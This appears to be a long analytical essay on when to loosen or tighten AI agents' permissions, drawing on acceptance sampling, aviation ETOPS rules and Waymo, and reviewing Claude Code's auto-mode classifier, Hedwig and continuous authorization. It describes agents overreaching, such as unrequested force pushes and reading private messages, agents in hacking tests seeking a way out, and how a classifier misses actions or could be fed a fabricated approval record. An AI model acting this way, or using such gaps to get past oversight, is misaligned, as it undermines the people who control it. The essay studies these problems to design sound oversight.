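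OpenAI previously concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered most dangerous. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the attacking model went unmonitored because the company had underestimated it. The new rule depends less on such guesses because it covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for every model at least as capable as one called Sol.

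A second development makes it hard to say how much of this the incident caused. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a model at that level, even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI immediately extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It confirmed the rating only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, so the stricter rule applied for 25 days while the rating was still uncertain.

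Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stressed the new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. Most of the framework it was rewriting dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company was still working on a framework to codify such practices. For a time, OpenAI's practice was stricter than its published rules, so comparing only the framework texts would not reveal the tightening.

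Anthropic tightened its safety rules without an incident prompting it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

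Two weeks is long enough to find frequent faults but not rare ones. If staff gave a new model 1,000 test tasks a day for two weeks and it made no harmful mistakes, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful mistakes would be about 3/14,000, or 2 in 10,000. That bound would apply only to the kinds of task they had tried. The delay and the wait are also voluntary. Anthropic chose to slow down nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, which is evidence that a flexible policy can lead to caution, but outsiders can't count on the company to do so again.

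### Learning or normalization

Barkett and colleagues, writing in September 2026, argue that the organizations developing AI are prone to the drift that preceded the Challenger and Boeing accidents. They identify four mechanisms:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who want to wait have to prove that waiting is necessary. At AI companies, the pressure comes from commercial rivals and from competition between the United States and China.
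- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat each release without a catastrophe as proof that both the model and the tests were good.
- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, simply because safety researchers, product teams and executives work separately.
- Erosion of independent oversight leaves developers to write, apply and enforce the rules that are supposed to restrain them. The expertise needed to check their work also accumulates inside the companies.

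Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies from five industries, including aviation, rail and healthcare, that found such dynamics in every one. The review is weaker support than it sounds because it collected only studies that already used the idea of normalization.

Barkett and colleagues call their contribution conceptual rather than empirical and write that "consistency is not proof". Revised policies and the departures of safety researchers are consistent with normalization, but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions. AI companies also know more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, though Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough.

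One proposed test uses the published revisions to distinguish learning from the normalization of deviance. If deviance is becoming normal, procedural wording should become more permissive over time, and provisions for adjusting to competitors should become more entrenched. If the companies are learning, the revisions should qualify or strengthen their capability thresholds. Timing should also help distinguish the two, since learning would follow new safety information, while normalization would follow competitive events.

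The table shows both patterns. Anthropic made its procedures less specific in 2024 and dropped its commitment to pause in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both now have provisions about competitors, and Anthropic's moved from a footnote in version 2.2 to the main justification for version 3.0. But Anthropic also added thresholds in 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI tightened its rules after new safety information in 2026.

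The test's wording causes part of the difficulty. The test counts Anthropic's July 2026 definition as learning because the definition "qualifies" a threshold, even though it makes the threshold harder to cross. Timing is also weak evidence, because competitive events are frequent. If a rival released an important model every two weeks, every policy revision would fall within a week of a release. Anthropic's policy has only nine versions and OpenAI's only two, too few for a reliable statistical comparison.

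The table does support the narrower conclusion that rules which could have made a company stop on its own became weaker, while duties to report became stronger. The companies justified the changes by citing rivals and practical difficulties rather than their good records, which fits production pressure better than false assurance. A better test would have coders judge each change without knowing its date or author, and then check whether the old rule would have blocked something the company did soon afterwards.

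The evidence on independent oversight is mixed. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic stopped promising the completely unredacted reports to all regularly cleared staff and promised them to at least 200 employees instead, citing sensitive information and the company's growth. Its yearly outside review of compliance covers procedures, not results, and Barkett and colleagues' central worry is that a company can follow every procedure and still drift. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team still exists.

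### The opposite ratchet

Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan described the opposite problem in *Going by the Book* (1982), a study of American regulation. In what they called the regulatory ratchet, officials add rules after accidents and scandals but seldom remove them. An official who repeals a rule may be blamed for the next accident, but hardly anyone is blamed for keeping a rule that is no longer useful. As rules accumulate, inspectors enforce some where they make no sense, and companies that were willing to cooperate become resentful.

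OpenAI's response to the July attack fits the first half of this account, but it is too early to know about the second half. Anthropic's history goes against the account, since the company weakened or removed several of its own rules within three years. Its complaint that fixed lists of controls for future models proved "overly rigid" is similar to Bardach and Kagan's.

The difference is probably due to who pays for a rule and who can repeal it. A government official does not pay a factory's compliance costs, but an AI company pays for its own safeguards and can change its policy with its board's approval. The company loses that power once a rule becomes law. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's have been a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices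 align with such requirements. The regulatory ratchet is more likely to apply to the rules in those laws than to the voluntary ones.

OpenAI's new monitoring is a voluntary rule that visibly uses a great deal of computing power. If it produces no serious alert for a year, someone at the company can argue that it has found nothing despite using so much. To judge that argument, OpenAI would need to know the monitors' detection rate.

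## Long-running regimes that relax rules on a good record

For decades, manufacturers and aviation regulators have relaxed safety checks in response to good records. Unlike most people who set an agent's permissions, they decided in advance how good a record must be to earn lighter checks and what would end them. Their oldest formula sets how many items an inspector tests in each delivery.

### Switching rules for inspecting goods

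A buyer of ammunition can't fire every round to check that it works. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests a random sample from each batch, or lot, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the number of defective items found. *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, from the American standards institute NIST, traces the method to army tables of the early 1940s, which merged in 1950 with work by the navy and Columbia University to form Military Standard 105. The military has since withdrawn the standard, but it has American and international civilian successors, which Vandenbemden (2026) describes in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*.

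The buyer and the producer first agree on an acceptable quality level, the highest average share of defective items they consider satisfactory. Tables then give the sample size and the number of defects allowed. In an example from IFS's *Acceptance Sampling*, a manual for business software, the agreed level is 0.65%. The inspector tests 125 items and accepts the lot if no more than two are defective.

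Under the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last military edition of the standard, inspection starts at a level called normal and can be tightened or reduced depending on how recent lots did.

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two lots out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | They accept five lots in a row |
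| Normal to reduced | They accept ten lots in a row, the samples contain few enough defects in total, production is steady, and reduced inspection seems desirable |
| Reduced to normal | They reject one lot, pass one only narrowly, see production become irregular, or find another good reason |
| Tightened to stopped | They reject five lots during one spell of tightened inspection. Sampling resumes, at the tightened level, only after the producer has taken corrective action |

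A producer needs at least ten accepted lots to earn reduced inspection and can lose it after one rejected lot. A producer on tightened inspection needs at least fifteen accepted lots to return to reduced inspection. Cook (2022), in *Military Standard 105*, notes that the procedures adapt to experience, but only by explicit rules.

In ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current international version, tightening is an "automatic protection" for the consumer, while loosening is an incentive that the responsible authority may grant or withhold. Claude Code's permission prompts, by contrast, offer to loosen a rule but never to tighten one.

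Under reduced inspection, inspectors also keep gathering evidence because they still test a smaller sample from every lot, whereas an allowlist entry usually ends the check altogether. The 2026 edition adds a level at which inspectors skip whole lots, but they randomly choose which lots to inspect, so the producer can't prepare those lots in advance. Under the older skip-lot rules that IFS describes, a single rejected lot suspends the skip-lot privilege, and the producer then has six lots in which to qualify again.

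### What ten accepted lots can show

Suppose that one producer's lots fail inspection 5% of the time and another's fail 20% of the time. Their chances of having ten lots accepted in a row are

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 and 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

With the sampling plan in IFS's example, the first producer makes about 0.65% defective items, the agreed limit, and the second makes about 1.23%, almost twice as many. If a buyer deals with equal numbers of each, about 15% of the producers that pass ten lots in a row will be the worse kind.

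Producers also get more than one attempt, because a single rejection under normal inspection only restarts the count. Under the rules about accepted and rejected lots alone, the better producer has a 91% chance of reaching reduced inspection before tightened inspection, and the worse one has a 24% chance. The worse producer would probably not stay on reduced inspection for long. If reduced inspection caught bad lots as often as normal inspection does, that producer's first rejection would come after five lots on average. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because reduced inspection uses smaller samples, which catch fewer bad lots.

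The 1999 international edition replaced the count of ten lots with a score. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) lists the new procedure among its main changes, and IFS gives the details. A producer needs 30 points for reduced inspection. Where the plan allows two or more defects, a lot earns three points only if it would also have passed at the next stricter quality level. Otherwise the score returns to zero, even if the inspector accepts the lot. In the example, a lot with one defective item in the sample earns three points, while a lot with two is accepted but resets the score to zero.

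| Share of defective items | Chance that ten lots in a row pass | Chance that ten lots in a row all earn points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | About 98% | 77% |
| 0.65% | About 60% | 11% |
| 1.23% | 11% | 0.2% |

Counting narrow passes as warnings makes the record far more informative. If the buyer again deals with equal numbers of producers at 0.65% and 1.23%, the 1.23% producers make up only about 2% of those that earn points on ten lots in a row, instead of 15%. Good producers have to wait longer, though only a little longer if they are well below the limit.

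Under another military standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916*, tightened inspection ends only when the producer has had a good run and has corrected the cause of the defects. OpenAI would have struggled to meet the second condition when it restarted its hacking tests on 7 July 2026, because the agents were as inclined as before to look for a way out.

### How twin-engine airliners earned longer routes

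For many years, American airlines could not fly a two-engine airplane on a route that took it more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at its speed on one engine. The limit was meant to ensure that if one engine failed over the ocean, the crew could land before the other failed too. As engines became more reliable, airlines pressed their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to let them fly farther from airports. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the agency relaxed the limit, beginning in 1977 with Caribbean flights up to 75 minutes from an airport.

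The permitted distance depends on how often engines of that type shut down in flight. Shutdowns are good events to count because an airliner can land safely on one engine, so a shutdown is dangerous only if something else also fails. Enough shutdowns occur to measure their rate long before anyone loses both engines over the sea.

| Longest permitted diversion | FAA guidance or rule | Most shutdowns allowed per 100,000 engine-hours | Chance that the second engine fails during the diversion |
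|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 2 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 330 minutes | 2007 rule for flights beyond 180 minutes | 1 | 1 in 18,000 |

The last column is an illustration, not the FAA's risk model. It multiplies the shutdown rate by the length of the diversion and assumes that the engines fail independently. At 180 minutes, for example, the chance of a second failure is 0.00002 × 3 = 0.00006. Longer diversions do not make a second failure more likely, because the stricter shutdown limits offset the extra time.

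According to the FAA's *Appendix K*, the agency normally wants at least 250,000 engine-hours before approving a type on its service record. That much flying would include about 12 shutdowns at the highest rate allowed for 120-minute approval, and five at the highest rate allowed for 180-minute approval. If an airplane's rate is above the 180-minute limit, its manufacturer also has to list corrections that would bring the rate down to that limit. The guidance that preceded the 2007 rule also required each airline to have a year of experience with that combination of airplane and engine for 120-minute approval, then a year of operating at 120 minutes for 180-minute approval.

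The rules may have made engines more reliable. Before 1985, the FAA thought the industry could do no better than two engine shutdowns per 100,000 hours. By 2007 the rate was one or lower, and extended flights had grown from fewer than 1,000 a month to more than 1,000 a day. The FAA gives much of the credit to its design and maintenance requirements. Engines would probably have improved somewhat without them, but manufacturers and airlines had a strong reason to find the cause of every shutdown because longer routes depended on it.

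### Reporting duties and small fleets

The FAA's *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* gives airlines 96 hours to report an engine shutdown. They must also report milder events, including diversions caused by a fault, unexpected changes in thrust, and fuel that leaks or that the engines can't use. The airline investigates the cause of each event and proposes a correction acceptable to the FAA.

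Airlines must also review their whole operation if their engine shutdown rate over the past 12 months exceeds 5 per 100,000 engine-hours for diversions up to 120 minutes, 3 for most longer diversions up to 180 minutes, or 2 beyond that. The airline then has 30 days to send the FAA a report. The manufacturer tracks the rate for the world fleet, which has stricter limits.

A small fleet can exceed its trigger by bad luck. The FAA gives an example of 100 twin-engine airplanes that each fly ten hours a day. They accumulate 730,000 engine-hours a year, so they could have seven shutdowns and stay below one per 100,000 hours. Ten such airplanes accumulate 73,000 engine-hours, and a single shutdown puts them above that rate for a year.

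The FAA therefore does not withdraw an airline's approval for a high shutdown rate alone. It acts if further shutdowns suggest that the airline's corrections are not working. If it finds a common cause or a fault in the airline's program, it may shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval until the airline fixes the problem. It can also restrict an airplane type for every American operator.

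Because the rate has consequences, airlines argued about what counts. Many comments on the proposed rule sought to reduce the number of events in the rate or the effect of exceeding it. Continental and United objected that an event could count even if the crew had not really shut the engine down. The FAA agreed to leave out restarts that the engine's control system performs automatically, but it still counts every case in which a pilot switches an engine off and on again, however briefly. It also leaves out engines that keep running without giving the desired thrust, though airlines must report those within 96 hours. With a fixed definition, such arguments still happen, but in public and before the next incident. OpenAI's statement that it had seen no "serious" circumvention did not rest on such a definition.

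### A withdrawal, and failures that the rate does not cover

In April 2018, the FAA cut the limit from 330 to 140 minutes for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines. AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reports that about a quarter of the 787 fleet had the affected engine type. Rolls-Royce had reported that long operation at high thrust might make an engine fail before the airplane reached an airport. A pilot who loses one engine runs the other harder, so a second failure would no longer be independent of the first, and the calculation in the table above would be too optimistic.

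According to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), the manufacturer's report prompted the restriction. The FAA did not wait for the shutdown rate to cross a limit, and the following January it restricted further versions of the engine on the same kind of evidence (FAA, 2019). A low count of incidents thus did not prevent restrictions when there was a credible account of how an accident could happen.

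The FAA also worried about shared causes of failure in maintenance. If a mechanic makes the same mistake on both engines, both may fail on one flight. Airlines therefore have to avoid servicing matching systems during the same visit if a mistake could disable them. If they can't avoid it, they must assign different technicians or have a second qualified person supervise, and then test the work.

Some dangers don't involve the engines. In August 2001, a twin-engine airliner landed without power in the eastern Atlantic because its crew had not known about a fuel leak. The FAA called this landing, and a similar one in 1983, extremely lucky. Excellent engines would not have helped, so the 2007 rule also requires a low-fuel warning on newly certified aircraft types. The FAA set separate requirements for fire suppression and communication.

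### Driverless cars on city streets and freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, also expanded in steps. It opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020 and later in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and it began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025. It needed the state's permission to expand in California.

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance. The result depends on which human drivers Waymo treated as comparable, but the record is far longer than the few million miles that Kalra and Paddock set as the minimum for assessing injuries.

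On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, having already paused and restored them once that year. A week later, its cars were still operating on city streets, giving more than half a million rides a week.

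California acted on events that do not appear in Waymo's injury statistics. That was reasonable, because the cars rarely encounter closed freeways, so an average over 270 million miles is little help in judging how they behave there. The state also withdrew only the permission that the evidence concerned. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

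### What the regimes have in common

| Feature | Acceptance sampling | Twin-engine flights | Driverless cars in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that people count before a disaster | Defective items in random samples | Engine shutdowns | Crashes, and lapses such as entering the closed freeway |
| Reporting | Inspectors record the result of each sample | Airlines report within 96 hours | Companies must report collisions |
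| Condition for loosening | A fixed number of lots or points | Fixed shutdown rates and service experience | Regulators' judgment |
| Outside authority | The buyer, or someone the parties agree on | The FAA | State regulators |
| Reversal | Automatic | A review is automatic, a withdrawal is not | Regulators' order |

Only acceptance sampling brings back its stricter rules without anyone's judgment. It can do so because a false alarm only means that the inspector tests some more items. Taking away an airline's ocean routes after one unlucky engine shutdown would do far more harm and, in a small fleet, would often be a mistake. Automatic tightening therefore works best when the extra checks are a small burden. Requiring an agent to ask for approval of one type of command again is closer to testing a few more items than to taking away an airline's routes.

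An outside authority helps only if it keeps checking. Because the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had a good rating, its regulator inspected it less. The FAA has detailed rules on engines, but it let Boeing's employees do much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX. In acceptance sampling, a good record reduces the number of tests by a fixed amount, so an inspector can't gradually stop testing because a producer seems trustworthy.

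### Applying the formulas to AI agents

Frequent model changes are the most obvious obstacle. ISO's 2026 standard applies to goods from one producer using one production process, and buyers have to apply it separately to each process. A new model is in effect a new process. The FAA likewise approves a particular combination of airplane and engine, and airlines need its review before substantially changing approved maintenance procedures. Airlines can spend two years flying to earn 180-minute approval because engines stay in service for decades. A company that replaces its agent's model every two months would use twelve models in two years.

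The approval of the Boeing 777 shows a way around part of this problem. The FAA let a new airplane qualify for extended flights without a service record. The manufacturer had to show that the new design did not have the faults behind earlier shutdowns, pass demanding tests on the ground and in the air, and track and correct problems both before approval and in early service. A developer could do the equivalent for a new AI model by rerunning the situations in which earlier models misbehaved, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, and then watching early use closely. This is harder for agents because engineers understand why an engine part cracked far better than why a model ignored an instruction, and because a model can pass an old test and fail a slightly different one.

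An agent's tasks vary more than an engine's. An engine does much the same work over land and sea, so the FAA can include hours from ordinary flights when it judges whether an engine type is fit for long ones. An hour that an agent spends reading files is poor evidence of how well it will delete them. To handle some variety, Military Standard 105 has inspectors apply the switching rules separately to each class of defect, and requires each lot to contain items of a single type made under similar conditions. An agent could likewise have separate records for reading, editing and deleting, but the record for deleting might stay very short.

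Most companies running agents are like the airline with ten airplanes, and the FAA's two levels of monitoring could help here. An AI developer could track the rate of a specific failure across all its customers, while each customer uses a higher trigger for its own agents. The pooled record would show problems too rare for any one customer to notice. This arrangement would work only if customers reported failures in the same way and let the developer see them, and many would be reluctant to share records that contain confidential work.

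Unreported failures are the hardest part of judging an agent's record. Pilots notice when an engine stops, but a user may never learn that an agent changed the wrong record. Random sampling helps because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem first. A reviewer could draw 125 of yesterday's completed actions and check each one against what the user asked for. The agent couldn't predict which actions the reviewer would pick, so it would gain less by behaving well only when observed. The reviewer would still have to recognize a wrong action, which takes more skill than measuring a machine part.

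Sampling is also unlikely to catch very rare failures. The Department of Defense's 1989 text covers quality levels of 0.01% or higher and warns against using the plans where defect rates are in parts per million. If an agent does serious damage once in 10,000 actions, a sample of 125 has about a 1.2% chance of including a case, and there is an 88% chance that ten daily samples would include none. The formula is a reasonable basis for relaxing checks on frequent, repairable errors such as badly named files. For an action that could destroy a customer database, a run of clean samples could lead to the same mistake that the rule of three warns against.

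Even factories that could use the switching rules often don't. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Sampling Inspection Procedures* (1995), which reprints an international text from 1985, lists the "reasons or excuses" people give: their product is special, production is intermittent, lots are small or come from several sources. People who run agents could say the same, and much of it would be true. But under Military Standard 105, irregular production is a reason to return from reduced to normal inspection. By the same rule, a company whose models and tasks change every few weeks would keep its ordinary approval requirements until the work became more regular.

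## Permission designs for AI agents: what has been built and tested

Inspection formulas need a long record of similar work, which few agents have. Claude Code's auto mode needs no record, because a classifier checks each action as the agent proposes it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it as a research preview on 24 March. The company opened it to all users on 10 July and made it the default for individual and team plans in August. Current versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan unless the user or organization has chosen another mode.

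### How auto mode decides

The program allows many actions without sending them to the classifier: reading and searching files, editing files inside the project folder, and running commands that match a user's narrow allow rules. The classifier reviews most of the rest, including other terminal commands and requests to websites. It first gives only a yes or no on whether to block the action, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is yes, it reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

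According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and text on a hostile web page can't reach it directly. But the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job abc123, for example, the classifier may be unable to distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it invented.

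Some of the rules protect the process that sets the agent's permissions. Auto mode sets aside the broadest allow rules, blocks changes to the agent's own permissions, and sends any attempt to write to Claude Code's settings to the classifier, even if an allow rule covers it. Anthropic says the classifier also blocks writes to the stored session transcripts. `/fewer-permission-prompts` drafts new rules from those transcripts, so an agent that could edit them could fabricate a record that supports loosening its permissions.

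After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, prompts return, but auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action in question. Unattended runs have no user to ask, so Anthropic originally ended them at this limit. Current versions stop the blocked action and let the agent continue, which gives it more chances to find a command that passes.

Blocks can also lead to looser rules. According to Anthropic, if the classifier has blocked several actions and the user has not described any trusted destinations, the program offers to run `/auto-mode-setup`. The user accepts or rejects the resulting draft as a whole.

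### What 52 cases can show

Anthropic tested the classifier on real actions by its employees' agents and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| Test | Cases | Error after the first pass | Error after both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

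The second pass removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of overreaching actions that get through. Anthropic accepted that increase to make the mode usable.

The false-alarm rate is precise because it comes from 10,000 cases, which give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. The miss rate is much less certain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which give an interval of about 9% to 30%. For a company that expects its agents to attempt 100 overreaching actions a year, the test results are consistent with anywhere from about 9 to 30 misses.

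Anthropic drew the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first pass and to choose what the classifier reads, so the classifier may do worse on new cases.

In one miss involving mistaken consent, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission for a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history. In others, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern". It tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

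Under the stricter principle in the current documentation, a user's approval in conversation must name the specific danger, such as which branch the agent may overwrite, and it normally covers one action. Permission for a whole type of action needs its own entry in the settings. A prohibition such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it. However, the classifier finds prohibitions by rereading the conversation, so a prohibition, unlike a deny rule, can be lost when the program shortens a long session.

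In March, Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had turned off permission checks, but arguably a step back for those who carefully reviewed every action. The August default applied to both groups and, as Vonk (2026) notes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, to people who had never thought about the choice. Anthropic justified the change by saying that auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Arkolith's *Claude Code Auto Mode Becomes the Default Next Week* reports that auto mode caught 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's testing. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6%, but they were mostly inattentive, so these figures are weak evidence of how auto mode compares with careful review.

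Even with few false alarms, most blocks may be mistakes. If 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, the classifier would block about 40 harmless actions and eight harmful ones. A user who looked into the blocks would find five in six unnecessary, and might then loosen the rules in good faith.

### Rules that users set in advance

Users can also decide beforehand which kinds of action need approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused every action. Another decided only on the ten actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them. The rest first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending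 money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who set their own rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action and 54% in the group with an AI reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves when prompted. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, while the people who decided on every action approved 40%.

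The rule-setters saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18 but still approved more overreach, which complicates the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. Perhaps their rules made them feel protected, but the designs differed in several ways, so the cause can't be isolated. Yan also assigned all the late recruits to the rule-setting group, which weakens the randomization.

### Hedwig: learning when to check in

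In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a programming agent that uses a developer's decisions to learn when to ask for approval. They first surveyed 21 engineers who use programming agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

Hedwig scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, earlier approvals and refusals, and the AI model's confidence. In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 run silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 run but appear in a summary, and those below 0.20 wait for the developer's decision. After each decision, Hedwig adjusts the weights of the features. Five approvals of changes to one file make Hedwig less likely to request approval for changes to that file, and three refusals make it more likely. Fixed prohibitions apply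 whatever the score, and the developer can withdraw trust from one area without erasing the trust built up in others.

The test covered two small programming tasks with 11 file changes. Shukla and colleagues invented a cautious and a permissive developer, and trained Hedwig on 20 artificial decisions from each. Another AI model judged which changes each developer would want to review. It chose four for the cautious developer. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, with the developer's preferences written into an instruction file, asked about two of the four. The model chose none for the permissive developer, but Hedwig still checked in four times. Claude Code did not check in.

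Shukla and colleagues ran each condition once and call the evaluation illustrative. Hedwig also started with a history of decisions that Claude Code did not have. No real developer took part in the test, so it can't show whether people would keep reading Hedwig's questions or whether its judgment would improve over months.

The design also treats approval as evidence of trust. In the test, a history with at least 90% approvals shifted Hedwig toward fewer check-ins and removed one checkpoint for low-risk plans. Claude Code's users approve 93% of prompts, so a typical user would meet that threshold, even one who had stopped reading the prompts. In a separate demonstration with three invented developers, training also increased the weight given to the model's own confidence in all three cases, which would give more freedom to an agent that is confident but wrong. Hedwig doesn't yet account for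 whether a change can be undone.

### Continuous authorization

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes basing an agent's authority on evidence that still applies. The owner sets a maximum level of authority that the agent can never exceed. Within that limit, a piece of evidence counts only if it is valid (for example, it has not expired) and applicable (current conditions match the ones it covers). A policy then converts the claims that the evidence supports into limits on what the agent may do. When a model is replaced, a test of the old model can remain valid as a historical record but no longer justify anything the new model does.

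Shajari tested the idea in simulated stock trading. The owner set a ceiling of $30,000 per order, and the evidence initially justified orders of up to $10,000 without approval. When the market entered a state that the evidence did not cover, the system removed live trading and allowed the agent only to propose practice orders of up to $1,000. When the market returned to normal, the system restored the earlier authority. Changing the model also reduced the agent's authority, but changing a dashboard's color theme had no effect.

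The system also numbers each state of authority and attaches the number to every approval. In one test, an agent obtained approval for an order under state 1, the evidence stopped applying, and the system moved to state 2. It then rejected the old approval before the order reached the simulated broker. OWASP, a software security organization, has described the problem this solves, in which a purchasing agent gets approval for a purchase, its user lowers the spending limit, and the agent completes the purchase under the old approval. OWASP recommends rechecking each action and setting time limits on permissions.

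These tests confirm that the software follows its rules when someone tells it that the market has changed. They don't show that it would detect a change nobody had anticipated, or that it would prevent harm. Shajari did not test expanding authority gradually after good results or reducing it after bad behavior, the parts that matter most for a permission loop.

| Design | Evidence so far | Main gap |
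|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Real and artificial actions, and wide deployment | Few real cases of overreach |
| Rules set by users | 113 people in a simulated day | Behavior over weeks, with real consequences |
| Hedwig | 11 file changes with invented developers | Any test with users |
| Continuous authorization | Scripted changes in simulated trading | Loosening or tightening in response to behavior |
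| Earned Authority, a related design that Shajari describes | A mathematical proof that assumes every action passes through the check | Whether real systems meet the assumptions |
| Time limits on permissions | OWASP's recommendation | A measured effect on harm |

### A conservative procedure, worked through

None of these studies tested a complete permission loop, but their parts can be combined into one. Suppose a company's agent edits 1,000 customer records a day, a person approves each edit, and the company can restore any record from a backup. The company will drop the approval step if it can show with 95% confidence that at most 1 edit in 1,000 is harmful.

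The company first limits the grant to one type of action, editing a single existing record. Deleting and exporting records need separate grants with separate counts. Software that sorts actions into types makes mistakes. When Yan simulated "never" rules, an AI classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools the rules should have blocked. So where possible, the company should enforce the limit through the database's own access rights.

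Reviewers then audit a random sample of the edits that the agent proposed. The sample has to include edits that the approver refused, and a harmful proposal counts as a failure even though it never ran. Otherwise the approver's work would make the agent look safer than it would be alone. If audits catch 80% of harmful edits, the bound for partly unnoticed harm requires

n ≈ 3/(0.001 × 0.8) = 3,750

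clean audited edits. At 125 audits a day, this takes 30 days. Edits that nobody audited don't count, however many of them passed without a complaint.

The company also needs evidence for the 80% figure, which it can get by mixing known bad edits into the sample and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 67%. Using 67% would raise the requirement to about 4,500 audits.

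An agent has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. One that causes harm once in 1,000 edits has a 5% chance of 3,750 clean audits. The chance rises to 55% at one in 5,000 and 74% at one in 10,000. Some good agents will fail at first, and the company has to accept this before it starts. If it restarts the count after each failure until the agent passes, an agent that causes harm once in 1,000 edits will have more than a 5% chance of passing.

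An agent that passes may edit records without approval for 90 days. The permission then expires unless someone renews it, so it can't stay in place for years because someone forgot about it. Random audits continue at 42 a day, about a third of the earlier rate, for a total of roughly 3,750 by the expiry date. Renewal depends on how the agent behaved without approvals. If its rate of harmful edits rose to 1 in 100, the audits would find a harmful edit after about three days on average.

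When the company replaces the model, the count returns to zero and the agent needs approvals again. Shajari would also reassess the agent's authority after relevant changes to its instructions, tools or memory. If the company replaces the model every 60 days and takes 30 days to qualify each one, the agent works without approvals half the time. Doubling the audits to 250 a day would shorten qualification to 15 days.

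A near miss brings approvals back the same day. If the agent tries to change the wrong customer's record and a lock stops it, the company requires approval for record edits again, finds and corrects the cause, and starts a new count, because the near miss puts the earlier evidence in doubt. Shajari's trading system, by contrast, restored authority as soon as the market returned to normal, which made sense because the old evidence applied again.

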